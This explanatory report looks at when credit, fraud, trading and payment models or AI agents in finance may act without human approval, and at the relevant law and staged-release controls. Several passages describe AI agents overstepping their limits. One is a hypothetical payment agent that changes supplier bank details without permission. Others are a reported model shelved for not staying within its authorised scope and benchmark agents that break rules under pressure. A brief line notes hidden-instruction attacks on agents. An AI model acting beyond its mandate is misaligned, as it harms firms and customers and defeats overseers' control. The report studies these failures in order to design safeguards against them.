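Commentators have offered two main explanations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) wrote that Zillow had struggled to judge the frothy pandemic housing market. Fortune (2021) cited Bank of America figures showing that annual growth in the number of homes sold for between $250,000 and $500,000 had dropped from 48% in May 2021 to about 3%. If Zillow had expected the boom to continue, it would have overpaid for nearly every home it bought that summer.

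The other explanation is adverse selection. In the 2022 revision of their study, Buchak and colleagues point out that listed homes were selling unusually fast. In June 2021, the typical home found a buyer within 30 days in about 67% of US metropolitan areas, compared with 5% a year earlier. Owners of good homes gain little from a quick cash offer in such a market, so those who still accept one are mostly people whose homes the buyer has overvalued. When the researchers simulated a market this fast, the iBuyer was wrong about roughly 80% of the homes it judged to be in good condition.

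In December 2020, before Zillow closed its home-buying business, the researchers had already described the danger of buying quickly with imperfect valuations, as Stanford GSB notes. That makes their account more convincing than one invented afterwards. But they applied it to Zillow only after the closure, and it rests on a simulation rather than Zillow's own purchases. They also decline to speculate about why Zillow kept expanding when other iBuyers seem to have cut back. Both explanations could be true, and the size of the write-downs can't distinguish between them. Someone with Zillow's records could check whether it overpaid by a similar percentage for every home or mainly for homes with hidden problems.

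Average accuracy figures wouldn't have been enough to decide whether Zillow's model could act alone, either. The company's annual report gives the median error of the Zestimate, its published valuation, as 2.65% for homes on the market and 7.26% for other homes. Those figures cover homes in general, so they don't measure the error among homes whose owners accept an offer, or how far prices will move before a resale.

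Buying a home takes days, so a human approver would have had time to review these purchases. An inspector could have reduced adverse selection by finding damp or a noisy road. But sellers accept a discount because they want a quick sale. Zhang, Lu and Gui, in *iBuyer vs Agent*, note that quick offers leave no time for a thorough inspection and force the buyer to rely on what the seller reports. In Buchak and colleagues' model, if a buyer needed ten extra days to reach the same accuracy, its share of sales would fall from about 5% to below 1%.

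An inspector would have been little help if the main error was in the market forecast, because visiting a house doesn't show what prices will be six months later. No single purchase would have shown that something was wrong, but a manager could have seen it by comparing 9,680 purchases with 3,032 sales.

### Fraudsters who repeat what works

Home sellers may exploit a model's mistakes without knowing that they are doing so. Fraudsters look for mistakes deliberately.

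The card-fraud model from the earlier example catches 90 of 100 frauds. Each fraudster it misses knows what they did and can do it again, even though the bank may see no connection between the ten missed frauds. Suppose one of them repeats the trick 400 times the next month and everything else stays the same. The model now catches 90 of 500 frauds, so its catch rate has fallen from 90% to 18% although the model hasn't changed. If each fraud is worth £500, the loss rises from £5,000 to £205,000.

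Fraudsters learn immediately whether a payment went through and often lose little when one fails, so they can try many times. The bank may not learn of the fraud until a customer complains weeks later. Past miss rates therefore tend to understate future ones, particularly for a model that acts alone and responds the same way every time. A trick that fools such a model will usually keep working until someone changes the model, whereas a second underwriter might catch a trick that fooled the first.

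Deng's daily allowance for rising risk suits gradual change, but it would have to be very large to cover a weakness that someone discovers and uses hundreds of times within a day. For each missed fraud, a bank should also ask whether someone could repeat it and how much money the bank would lose before anyone noticed, because one miss that anyone can copy may deserve more attention than nine that depended on luck.

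AI agents give attackers another way in, through instructions hidden in the documents and messages they read.

No human approver has time to stop a fraudulent card payment. There is time to review a loan application or a delayed transfer, but each case in a repeated fraud may look ordinary. Selective automation also sends reviewers only the cases where the model has low confidence, so they never see the ones it gets confidently wrong. An investigator who compares cases is more likely to catch the fraud than an approver who sees them one by one. For example, forty new accounts with the same phone number are suspicious even if every application looks fine.

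### Agents that exceed their mandate

The loss from an ordinary mistake is usually limited by the size of the task. If an agent that pays invoices sends £4,000 to the wrong supplier, the firm can lose £4,000. Suppose the agent instead clears an error message by changing a supplier's stored bank details, which it has no permission to do. Every later payment to that supplier may then go to the wrong account. Each mistake counts as one error in the agent's record, but the second could cost as much as the agent's access to the firm's systems allows.

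Leading developers have not solved this problem. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A firm therefore can't assume that a more capable model will respect its limits better, though this case doesn't show how often a payment agent built on such a model would exceed its mandate at a bank.

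Tests in financial settings, such as Econ-SafeBench's runs with a rising target, support the same conclusion. Agents with the same target have the same reason to break the rule, so their violations are likely to happen at the same time.

A human approver can stop this kind of error more easily than they can spot a future default, because they can check a proposed action against a written list of what the agent may do. But the action may never reach them. If the firm requires approval only for payments, an agent can change bank details without review. Approval works here only if the firm's systems block the action until a person approves it. A supervisor who reads the agent's own summary at the end of the day is too late to stop the action, and depends on the summary being accurate.

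### Failures that several firms share

Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants. If their errors were independent, all three would refuse only one good applicant in 8,000. If they all buy the same model and apply the same threshold, they would all refuse one in 20. Real lenders fall in between, because even those with different models often use the same credit records. Each lender's error rate is 5% in every case, so none can detect the difference from its own results. An underwriter who reviews a refusal may correct it, but probably won't know that the other two lenders relied on the same model.

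Shared errors can also move markets. The warnings from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee and the AI Consortium, described earlier, are about what could happen and do not show that it has.

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, September 2026) provides the most direct experimental evidence. It placed AI agents in simulated financial crises. In one simulation, 15 depositors decide over 12 rounds whether to leave their money in a bank. The bank pays withdrawals first from cash and then by selling assets at a discount, so every withdrawal weakens it. In another simulation, eight creditors decide in turn whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets pay out later. The bank and the borrower can each survive if enough agents keep their money in.

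Nobody had instructed the agents to cause a crisis, but banks collapsed in 27 of 35 simulation runs (77%) and borrowers in 29 of 35 (83%), usually before the borrower's first assets had paid out. A third simulation, in which backers pledge money to a new project, failed in only 8 of 35 runs because waiting does no immediate damage there.

Fu and colleagues also let agents make binding promises. In the bank simulation, depositors could form a coalition whose members left their money in unless they gave notice. The table shows how many of five runs each model survived when it played every role.

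| Model | Bank survived | Bank survived with coalitions allowed | Borrower survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-sol | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| GLM | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| MiniMax | 2 | 5 | 2 |

DeepSeek's agents saved the bank in every run but never saved the borrower, so a firm can't assume that a model that behaves steadily in one kind of crisis will do so in another. Coalitions cut bank failures from 27 to 9 but made no difference for GPT-terra. Early promises seem to matter most. Among runs with some form of promise, 82% succeeded when agents had committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. This is a correlation, and agents may commit more readily when things are already going well.

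The failure rates are not forecasts for real banks. The researchers deliberately set the conditions near the point where failure becomes likely. Even so, when four of the models were tested under more favourable conditions, the bank survived only 3 of 20 runs. Every agent in a run used the same model, whereas a real market would mix models and people. Each result for a model comes from five runs. The study also had no human players, so it can't show whether AI agents are more prone to panic than people are. Human customers of Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day in March 2023.

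The study is still useful because it shows what testing one agent at a time would miss. If a bank is weakening and other depositors are leaving, withdrawing may be the right decision for the client. A tester who judged each withdrawal separately might find almost no errors in a run that ended with the bank's collapse.

A human approver would probably have approved most of these withdrawals for the same reason. The approver sees one client's money and a bank in trouble, and doesn't know how many other depositors intend to stay. Requiring approval would at least slow the withdrawals, which might give the bank or its supervisor time to act. But a firm that waits for approval while its competitors' agents withdraw immediately may find no money left for its client, so it has a strong reason to remove the delay.

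## What the law and supervisors allow

A lender that lets a credit model refuse applicants without anyone reading the file faces different rules in Frankfurt, London and Chicago. In Frankfurt, the lender must first fit within an exception to a general ban. In London, it needs an exception only if it uses sensitive data such as health records, but it must offer a human review to anyone who asks. In Chicago, federal law doesn't require the lender to involve a person at any stage, but the lender must give applicants the actual reasons for a refusal.

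These are the positions in December 2026. They may not last, because lawmakers and supervisors changed several of the relevant rules during the year.

### The EU's ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The regulation's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

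A firm may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

The contract exception seems to fit lending, but data protection authorities read "necessary" narrowly. A lender with 50,000 online applications a day can argue that its staff could not review them all. The lender in the opening example would have a weaker argument, because it already pays underwriters to look at every loan. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A lender would need to check that this wording has become law before relying on it.

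Article 22 protects individuals, so it doesn't cover a loan to a company or an order on a stock exchange. Whether it covers a decision about a payment depends largely on the harm. Blocking one card payment for ten minutes is probably not significant enough, but freezing someone's only account could be.

### When the score is already the decision

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to an employee. The case involved SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving their SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, the agency described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

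The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court reasoned that if only the lender's step counted, applicants would be left unprotected, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency that could explain it would have no obligations to them.

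The ruling concerned an outside agency, but its reasoning also poses a problem for a lender that uses its own model. If the model's recommendation nearly always determines the outcome, the underwriter's signature may not count as a decision. The Court set no percentage for this, so an agreement rate can't settle the matter. A lender that wants to show that its underwriters really decide needs evidence that they examine the files, such as how often they catch planted errors.

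In February 2025 the Court ruled on what a firm must explain after an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a copy of the formula would not be enough. It suggested that the firm might meet this duty by explaining how different personal data would have changed the result.

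### What counts as human involvement

The EU's data protection authorities addressed token human review in guidelines revised in 2018. A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An underwriter who spends 40 seconds looking only at the model's figures might therefore fail the test if the file also contains a letter from the applicant's new employer.

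This standard covers the reviewer's position and inputs, but not the results of the review. A reviewer can have full authority, read every page and still miss most of the model's errors. A lender could therefore meet the legal test with reviewers who add nothing. However, a firm that has measured the share of errors its reviewers catch would have much better evidence to show a regulator than an organisation chart.

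### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means automated analysis of personal characteristics such as someone's finances or reliability. Ministers can settle by regulation whether particular kinds of involvement are meaningful.

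More importantly, a firm no longer needs one of the three exceptions for most decisions. A lender can refuse applicants automatically on the same legal basis it uses for its other data processing. It must tell people about the decision, let them make representations, and give them a way to get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, so a life insurer needs explicit consent or a narrower legal ground to refuse cover automatically because of someone's medical history.

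In effect, a British lender no longer needs human review in place to launch a model, but it must offer review to people who ask. That makes selective automation much easier to justify legally, though the lender still needs staff who can reverse a refusal. A firm can't provide this review if nobody there can explain or override the model.

### Duties on credit models in the EU

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with those that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It exempts systems that detect financial fraud from the credit category. A bank can therefore have very different obligations for its credit model and its fraud model, even if the fraud model's errors do more harm.

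A high-risk system may still act alone. Article 14 requires the developer to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article does not require a person to approve each loan, although for certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, it requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it. The lack of a similar rule for credit was evidently deliberate.

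The lender must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. It must tell applicants that it is using such a system and, if asked, explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for credit systems. Systems already in use by the start date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but a lender that expects to rebuild its model every year or two would gain little from this exemption.

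The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive set an earlier date, requiring member states to apply new national rules from 20 November 2026. If a creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, including an explanation and a review of the decision. This right is much wider than Article 22, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender must therefore offer the review even if its model only advises.

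### Reasons for a refusal in the US

Under American federal law, a lender's main duty arises when it refuses credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. An applicant who is refused is entitled to the specific principal reasons, and failing to reach the lender's qualifying score isn't a specific enough reason. The official commentary also requires the lender to disclose a reason it actually relied on even if the applicant may not see how it relates to repayment, such as the age of the car they want to buy.

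The commentary covers selective automation well, even though it long predates modern AI. If a scoring system refuses an applicant, the reasons given must come from the factors it scored. If the score falls in a middle band and an underwriter then refuses the applicant, the reasons must come from both the score and the underwriter's assessment. A lender that passes doubtful cases to underwriters therefore has to record why the underwriter refused, as well as what lowered the score.

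The duty to give reasons for a refusal is easier to meet with a scoring model than with an agent. A lender can calculate how much each input lowered a score, though for complex models the result depends on the method used. A language model can write a fluent explanation that doesn't match the factors that led to the refusal. If a lender can't trace a refusal to those factors, it has no reliable reasons to send the applicant and shouldn't let the agent refuse anyone by itself.

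### Trading without anyone's approval

Securities regulators accept that nobody approves each order and focus on limiting the damage. The SEC's 2010 market access rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their systems must automatically reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have a price or size that looks wrong, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, with limited exceptions, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

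The SEC brought its first enforcement case under this rule against Knight Capital. Knight's $12 million fine was far smaller than its trading loss, so the risk of such a loss gives firms a much stronger reason than the fine does to make sure their limits can block orders.

EU rules define algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer determines features of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. A firm must test its algorithms away from the live market, and a person designated by senior management must authorise each launch or substantial update. At first, the algorithm may trade only within preset limits, for example on the number of instruments and the size of its orders. The firm also needs a kill function that can cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, and its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem.

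At Knight's rate of about 1,500 trades a second, a five-second alert would have come after roughly 7,500 trades. Automatic limits therefore have to stop most bad orders, and the alert is for those that get through.

These rules were written with conventional algorithms in mind, but an AI agent that chose and placed trades would presumably fall within the same definitions. The agent would be harder to test because its responses vary, but the limits on orders would work equally well for both kinds of system, since they don't depend on how the system reached its decision.

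### American guidance on conventional models

For most other uses of models, American bank supervisors let the bank decide whether a model may act alone or only advise. The main document is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve issued on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced SR 11-7, which American banks had used since 2011, and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

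Under SR 26-2, a bank generally validates a model before first using it. Validation covers the model's design and compares its outputs with actual outcomes. If the bank has to use the model sooner, for instance because of an urgent business need, the regulators consider it sound practice to pay closer attention to the model's limitations, inform the people concerned and choose suitable controls, such as limits on the model's use or closer monitoring. A lender whose three-year loans haven't matured could likewise let its model decide only small loans until it has more results.

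The regulators suggest matching the rigour of these checks to the model's importance, which depends on its purpose and on how much the bank's decisions rely on it. SR 26-2 has no separate category for a model that acts without approval, but it recommends considering further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original application. Moving a credit model from advising underwriters to replacing them is arguably such an extension, even if the code and the borrowers stay the same. The change removes the underwriters' judgement, which was one of the controls when the bank validated the model.

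SR 26-2 isn't itself enforceable, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. But regulators can still act if poor management of model risk, such as skipping validation, leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". It would therefore cover the scoring model inside the first section's loan agent, but not the agent that releases the funds. A bank that validated only the part covered would not have tested the payment step. For anything outside its scope, the guidance only refers the bank to its own risk management and governance.

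In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the three regulators would soon publish a request for information on how banks use AI, including agents. The request was still only planned in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) shows no such request up to 13 November, but it may still have been published, because the list skips one number and another agency could have published it. The FDIC has issued a separate request about its examinations of banks' IT, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

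### What American examiners ask about agents

The OCC issued a framework on 4 November 2026 for examiners who review banks' use of generative AI and agents. Like other federal agencies, it now calls the technology "super intelligence". The framework creates no new requirements and, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), banks aren't expected to assess themselves against it. Banks will probably still read it closely because examiners may use it to decide what to ask.

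Unlike SR 26-2, the framework treats autonomy as a risk factor, along with others such as an action's consequences and whether the bank can reverse it. It sorts uses into four illustrative tiers. Tier 4, the lowest, covers tools under human control with no exposure of customer or financial data, and Tier 1 covers systems with significant autonomy and a possible effect on customers or finances, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in Tier 1 but AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2. A bank that removes the underwriter from a lending decision could therefore move that use into Tier 1 without changing the model. The tiers don't come with fixed controls, so the bank would still have to work out which controls the change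 requires.

In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. SR 26-2 excludes software that only follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so a scripted payment agent could fall outside that guidance and still attract an examiner's attention under the newer framework.

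Examiners may look at two kinds of human control. A person can approve an action before it takes effect, or can monitor a system that acts independently. Monitoring counts only if the person can intervene in practice, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Knight's senior staff would have struggled to meet that requirement, because they saw the positions growing but couldn't find the source.

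Having a human approver may not be enough to satisfy the framework. According to Greenberg Traurig, it requires the reviewer to have expertise, information, authority and enough capacity to reject or halt an action, and it warns that a high volume of approvals can undermine oversight. The capacity requirement goes further than the EU's guidelines on human involvement, and it is useful because an examiner can calculate capacity. If an employee approves 600 payments by AI agents in an eight-hour day, each one gets at most 48 seconds, and the bank would have to explain what a person can check in that time.

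The OCC also suggests that banks define in advance, in testable terms, what an agent may do alone and what needs approval. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a bank may treat any activity outside those boundaries as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. Under that approach, an agent that opens a stranger's account before making the right payment would have failed.

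Mayer Brown notes that the framework's language is permissive, saying that banks "may" document some things and "could" consider others. Even so, supervisors were asking about these matters before the framework appeared. According to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), American regulators were asking banks in October 2026 whether people remained involved in key decisions and how the banks would shut an agent down. How much pressure examiners can put on banks with such questions depends on what they can do about a poor answer. FedScoop reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the three regulators to reverse recent policy changes that, in her view, curb examiners' enforcement powers and leave banks more exposed to cyber threats.

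### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, took a different approach to scope. Its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, issued on 7 October 2026, apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. A bank can therefore assess a loan agent and the scoring model inside it under one set of expectations. (IMDA's framework for agents, mentioned earlier, is a separate document that isn't specific to finance.)

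A firm must consider how much autonomy it has given a system and the consequences if the system performs badly, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. In its consultation draft, MAS included autonomy in a factor called reliance, along with the degree of human oversight, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting call for closer scrutiny. For low-risk uses such as proofreading emails, basic rules on matters like confidential data are enough.

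MAS's expectations do not apply yet. From 7 October 2027, firms should have their oversight arrangements in place, with an inventory of their AI systems and a way of assessing the risks. The expectations on controls, including testing, monitoring and human oversight, follow on 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. A firm that launches an autonomous model in early 2027 would have more than a year and a half before MAS expected the full set of controls. But the firm would bear the model's losses from the first day, so it would make little sense to wait that long to put the controls in place.

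MAS also plans to consult firms in 2027 on whether agents need additional guidance, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. A bank that designs controls for an agent now may have to revise them before the second deadline.

### How the approaches compare

| Rule | May the model act alone? | Main condition | Status in December 2026 |
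|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | For significant decisions about individuals, only under an exception | Safeguards such as human intervention on request | In force |
| UK Act of 2025 | Yes, with stricter conditions for sensitive data | Human intervention on request and a way to contest | In force since February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, credit systems | Yes | People can oversee, override and stop the system | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
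| US credit-refusal rules | Yes | Specific and accurate reasons | In force |
| US and EU trading rules | Yes | Automatic limits on orders; EU firms also need testing and a kill function | In force |
| SR 26-2 | The bank decides | Validation, generally before first use | Issued, but not enforceable in itself; excludes agents |
| OCC framework | The bank decides | Stronger controls where failure would do more harm | In use by examiners; no new requirements |
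| MAS guidelines | The firm decides | Controls in proportion to risk, including autonomy | Issued; phased in from October 2027 |

Compliance with privacy law depends on who made the decision, while compliance with the trading rules depends on how much damage the system can do. Potential damage is easier to check because an examiner can send an oversized order through a test system and see whether it gets blocked. Judging whether an underwriter was really making the decisions takes weeks of case records.

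The two kinds of rule also protect different parties. A cap on orders protects the firm and the market but doesn't help an applicant whom a credit model has misjudged. Article 22 gives that applicant some protection, but it wouldn't stop a lender that met the conditions of an exception from approving thousands of bad loans because of a faulty data feed.

### Should the law require a person to decide?

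The case for such a law is strongest for an applicant unlike anyone in the model's training data, such as a woman whose income fell while she cared for a dying parent. A person can hear her explanation and act on it before she loses the house she wanted to buy. The lender has little reason to arrange this voluntarily, because most of the harm falls on her. A legal requirement also doesn't depend on the lender's statistics, which may come from a short record that includes few people like her. Some supporters would want the rule even if it didn't improve accuracy, because they think anyone who is refused something important is owed a decision by a person who can be held accountable for it.

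Opponents of requiring human decisions can point to the randomised car-loan trial, in which the machine did better than the underwriters. A law requiring that lender to have people decide every loan would probably have left it with more borrowers in default. The trial didn't test underwriters who had the machine's advice, but it does show that requiring a person to decide can lead to worse decisions.

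The more damaging objection is that a firm can comply without reducing errors. It can pay someone to click "approve" while the model's mistakes go through as before. This can be worse than open automation if managers drop the sample audits or the daily cap because a person is supposedly checking. Managers can also blame that employee when something goes wrong, even though the employee never had time to read the file.

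The guidelines on Article 22, the UK Act and the OCC's framework all reject token human involvement, but none of them sets how many errors a reviewer has to catch. A regulator therefore has to infer the quality of the review from job descriptions, timings and override rates. Lawmakers could instead require firms to report what share of planted errors their reviewers catch, though firms would be tempted to plant easy ones unless the regulator chose the cases.

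Giving applicants a right to review after a refusal avoids some of this waste. Suppose a lender refuses 4,000 people a year and has £100,000 for human review. If a person must look at every refusal, the lender can spend £25 on each. If only one refused applicant in ten asks for a review, it can spend £250 on each review, which would pay for a phone call and a careful look at the documents. Those applicants may also bring facts the model didn't have.

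The other 3,600 get no review, and some of them were wrongly refused but didn't know they could ask for one or had no time to. People who receive a loan they can't afford rarely complain until it is too late. The lender would therefore have to state the right to review clearly in the refusal letter and have someone investigate a random sample of uncontested decisions.

For consumer loans, reviewing decisions when customers ask seems a better use of reviewers than a law requiring them to sign every file. That wouldn't work for a large instant transfer, because the money may be gone before the customer can ask for a review. For such transfers, the law would do more good by requiring a control before the payment leaves. It could let the bank choose between a person who has time to check the payment and a hard limit that the agent can't exceed.

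## Conditions for going live and for staying live

A bank can't learn from old cases alone whether a hard limit will block a payment or whether an approver will notice a wrong account number. It can find out more safely by giving the model authority in stages, so that early mistakes do little damage.

Suppose a bank has built an agent that pays suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and instructs the payment. A release in four stages might look like this, with illustrative figures:

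| Stage | What the bank learns | Evidence for moving on | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running: the agent decides on live invoices but can't pay them | How often it would pay the wrong account or amount | 3,000 invoices with no wrong payee, and an explanation for every disagreement with staff | Any attempt to act outside its mandate |
| A person approves each payment | Whether the live connections work and whether approvers catch errors | The agent's proposals stay within the error limit before anyone corrects them, and approvers catch at least 80% of planted errors | An error that recurs after a fix |
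| The agent pays alone, up to £500 each and £20,000 in any 24 hours | Whether errors come to light without an approver | Three months of random audits within the error limit, and a successful rehearsal of the stop control | A payment outside the limits, or a serious error that staff learn about only from a supplier |
| The agent pays alone under wider limits | Whether the error rate holds for larger payments | Fresh audits before each further increase | An error rate above the limit among the newly permitted payments |

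During shadow running, the agent never sees the consequences of its decisions. It instructs a payment and gets a simulated confirmation, whereas the real payment system might time out or send an incomplete reply. The clerks can also be wrong, so if they and the agent disagree about 60 invoices, someone has to find out who was right about each one. A lender that shadow-runs a credit model won't learn whether the applicants its underwriters refused would have repaid.

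When people approve each payment, the bank has to count all the agent's errors, including those the approvers correct. If the agent proposes 40 wrong payments in 2,000 and the approvers catch them all, the bank makes no wrong payments, but the agent's error rate is still 2%. A bank that looked only at completed payments would not discover this error rate until after it had removed the approvers.

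In the third stage, the cap limits how much the bank can lose. If staff reconcile the account every morning, a fault that misdirects every payment can cost at most £20,000 before they have a chance to see it. But hundreds of correct £300 payments are weak evidence that the model will handle a £50,000 one correctly, so the bank should raise the limits gradually and change one thing at a time. If it doubles the cap and adds foreign suppliers in the same week, it may not be able to tell which change caused a rise in errors. IMDA also recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring, because a firm can't anticipate all of an agent's risks before launch.

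### A trading agent that passed its checks

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a very small release that moved from human approval to autonomy. AllPath is a trading agent that one person has run since August 2026 on a paper account, which uses live market prices but no real money. Conventional software watches the positions and applies the trading rules. Each night the agent reviews the day and proposes changes to those rules. For the first two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve each change. For the next five weeks, changes took effect automatically if they passed checks in the code.

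In the first period the operator approved four changes and rejected two. Both rejected changes had passed every check, but they would have let the agent buy nearer the market price after a rise. The operator thought semiconductor shares were cyclical and preferred to wait for a fall. The median decision took 8.8 hours, and the slowest took more than three days because of a weekend.

In the second period, 56 changes took effect and the checks blocked none. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added by itself, typically about eight days after it added them. That is a long time for unwanted rules to control real money, although, as Zhang points out, a removal doesn't prove that a rule was wrong.

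The most useful findings came from faults in the surrounding system:

- Four strategies that were supposed to be live had the status "draft" for days. The monitoring software ignored drafts, so their stop-losses (rules that sell when a price falls too far) were inactive, although every screen displayed the strategies as normal.
- A broker's system reported success without supplying an order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted and used up five rules that could each trigger only once, but the trades never existed.
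- A screen displayed the time at which AllPath submitted an order as though the trade had happened then. The operator misunderstood the position for 17 hours.

A backtest runs trading rules on past prices. It has no broker to send a faulty reply and no operator to misread a screen, so it would not have revealed any of these faults. The operator found all three by hand. AllPath now shows a "not monitored" badge on inactive strategies and treats a reply without an order number as an error.

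The operator is the study's first author and had no money at stake. The record covers seven and a half weeks, during which the market changed, and only 12 stock orders went through human approval. AllPath also has a circuit breaker that restores human approval after a large fall in the account's value, but it never tripped. The study is good evidence that such faults occur, but it can't show how often or whether human approval made the agent safer.

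### Criteria written before the results

When a pilot produces errors, the people who want to launch can usually find a reason to discount some of them, such as that an invoice was badly scanned or came from a supplier the bank is about to drop. Each excuse may be reasonable by itself.

Suppose the bank passes an agent only if it makes no more than one error in 473 payments. An agent that gets 1% of payments wrong has about a 5% chance of passing. If the project team excuses half of the errors, that chance rises to about 32%, even though the pass mark hasn't changed.

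Before the pilot starts, the bank should write down the pass mark, what counts as an error, which cases it will exclude and who will judge the doubtful ones. The judge should not be someone whose bonus depends on the launch.

Criteria set in advance can be wrong. A bank might discover that it had counted harmless differences in payment references as errors, and it shouldn't reject a good agent for that. It can correct its definition of an error, but it should then test the agent on new cases, because the team already knows how the old ones will come out under the new definition.

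### Limits, permitted actions and approvals

Limits on the size of each payment, the number of payments and total exposure stop a small fault from becoming a large loss. The bank needs all three, because a cap of £500 per payment won't stop an agent from making 10,000 payments. The payment system also has to enforce the limits, because an agent can misread or ignore a prompt telling it not to exceed £500. IMDA distinguishes structural and rule-based controls from those in the prompt.

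Someone should test the limits on a copy of the live system by attempting one payment that is too large, then many small ones that together exceed the daily cap. Reading the settings isn't enough. One of AllPath's strategies capped positions at "12", meaning 12%, but the system recorded weights as fractions, so 20% was 0.2 and no position could ever reach the cap. The agent noticed this in a nightly review, but an attempt to exceed the cap would also have exposed it. A trading firm should also check that its limits don't block sales, which could trap it in a losing position. For this reason, AllPath's value caps never block the closing of an option position.

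A list of permitted actions guards against an agent using access nobody meant it to have. Listing permitted actions is safer than listing forbidden ones, because nobody can foresee every bad action. AllPath's agent may rewrite a strategy's trading rules but can't approve its own proposals or change who has to authorise its trades. To test the list, someone should log in with the agent's credentials and try actions that are not on it, such as changing a supplier's bank details. The system should refuse each one.

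The model needs human approval for actions the firm can't reverse. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale, and recommends approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an agent deletes a database or makes a payment above a set amount. Certavixx Technologies, a company that responded to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, says the controls in a report by the board include dual authorisation for financial transactions.

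An approval should also apply only to the exact action the approver saw. AllPath's developers found while building it that approving an old proposal could silently undo a newer change that tightened a stop-loss. The system now rejects a proposal if the strategy has changed since the agent wrote it. A bank can test for the same fault by changing the account number on an invoice after a person has approved it, then checking that the payment goes back for approval.

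### Stopping the agent and working without it

A stop control has to work even when, as at Knight Capital, nobody understands the fault, so it should cut off the agent's access to the payment system instead of sending it a stop command.

The bank should rehearse stopping the agent on the live system, preferably without warning the staff on duty, and time it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, in another response to the Financial Stability Board, proposes measuring how long a firm takes to detect, contain and reverse erroneous actions. Suppose the invoice agent makes 40 payments an hour, averaging £300 each. If staff take 20 minutes to notice a fault and another 10 to stop the agent, about 20 payments worth £6,000 in total will have gone out. The rehearsal should also cover half-finished tasks, because an agent that restarts without a record of what it has already paid may pay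 the same invoices again.

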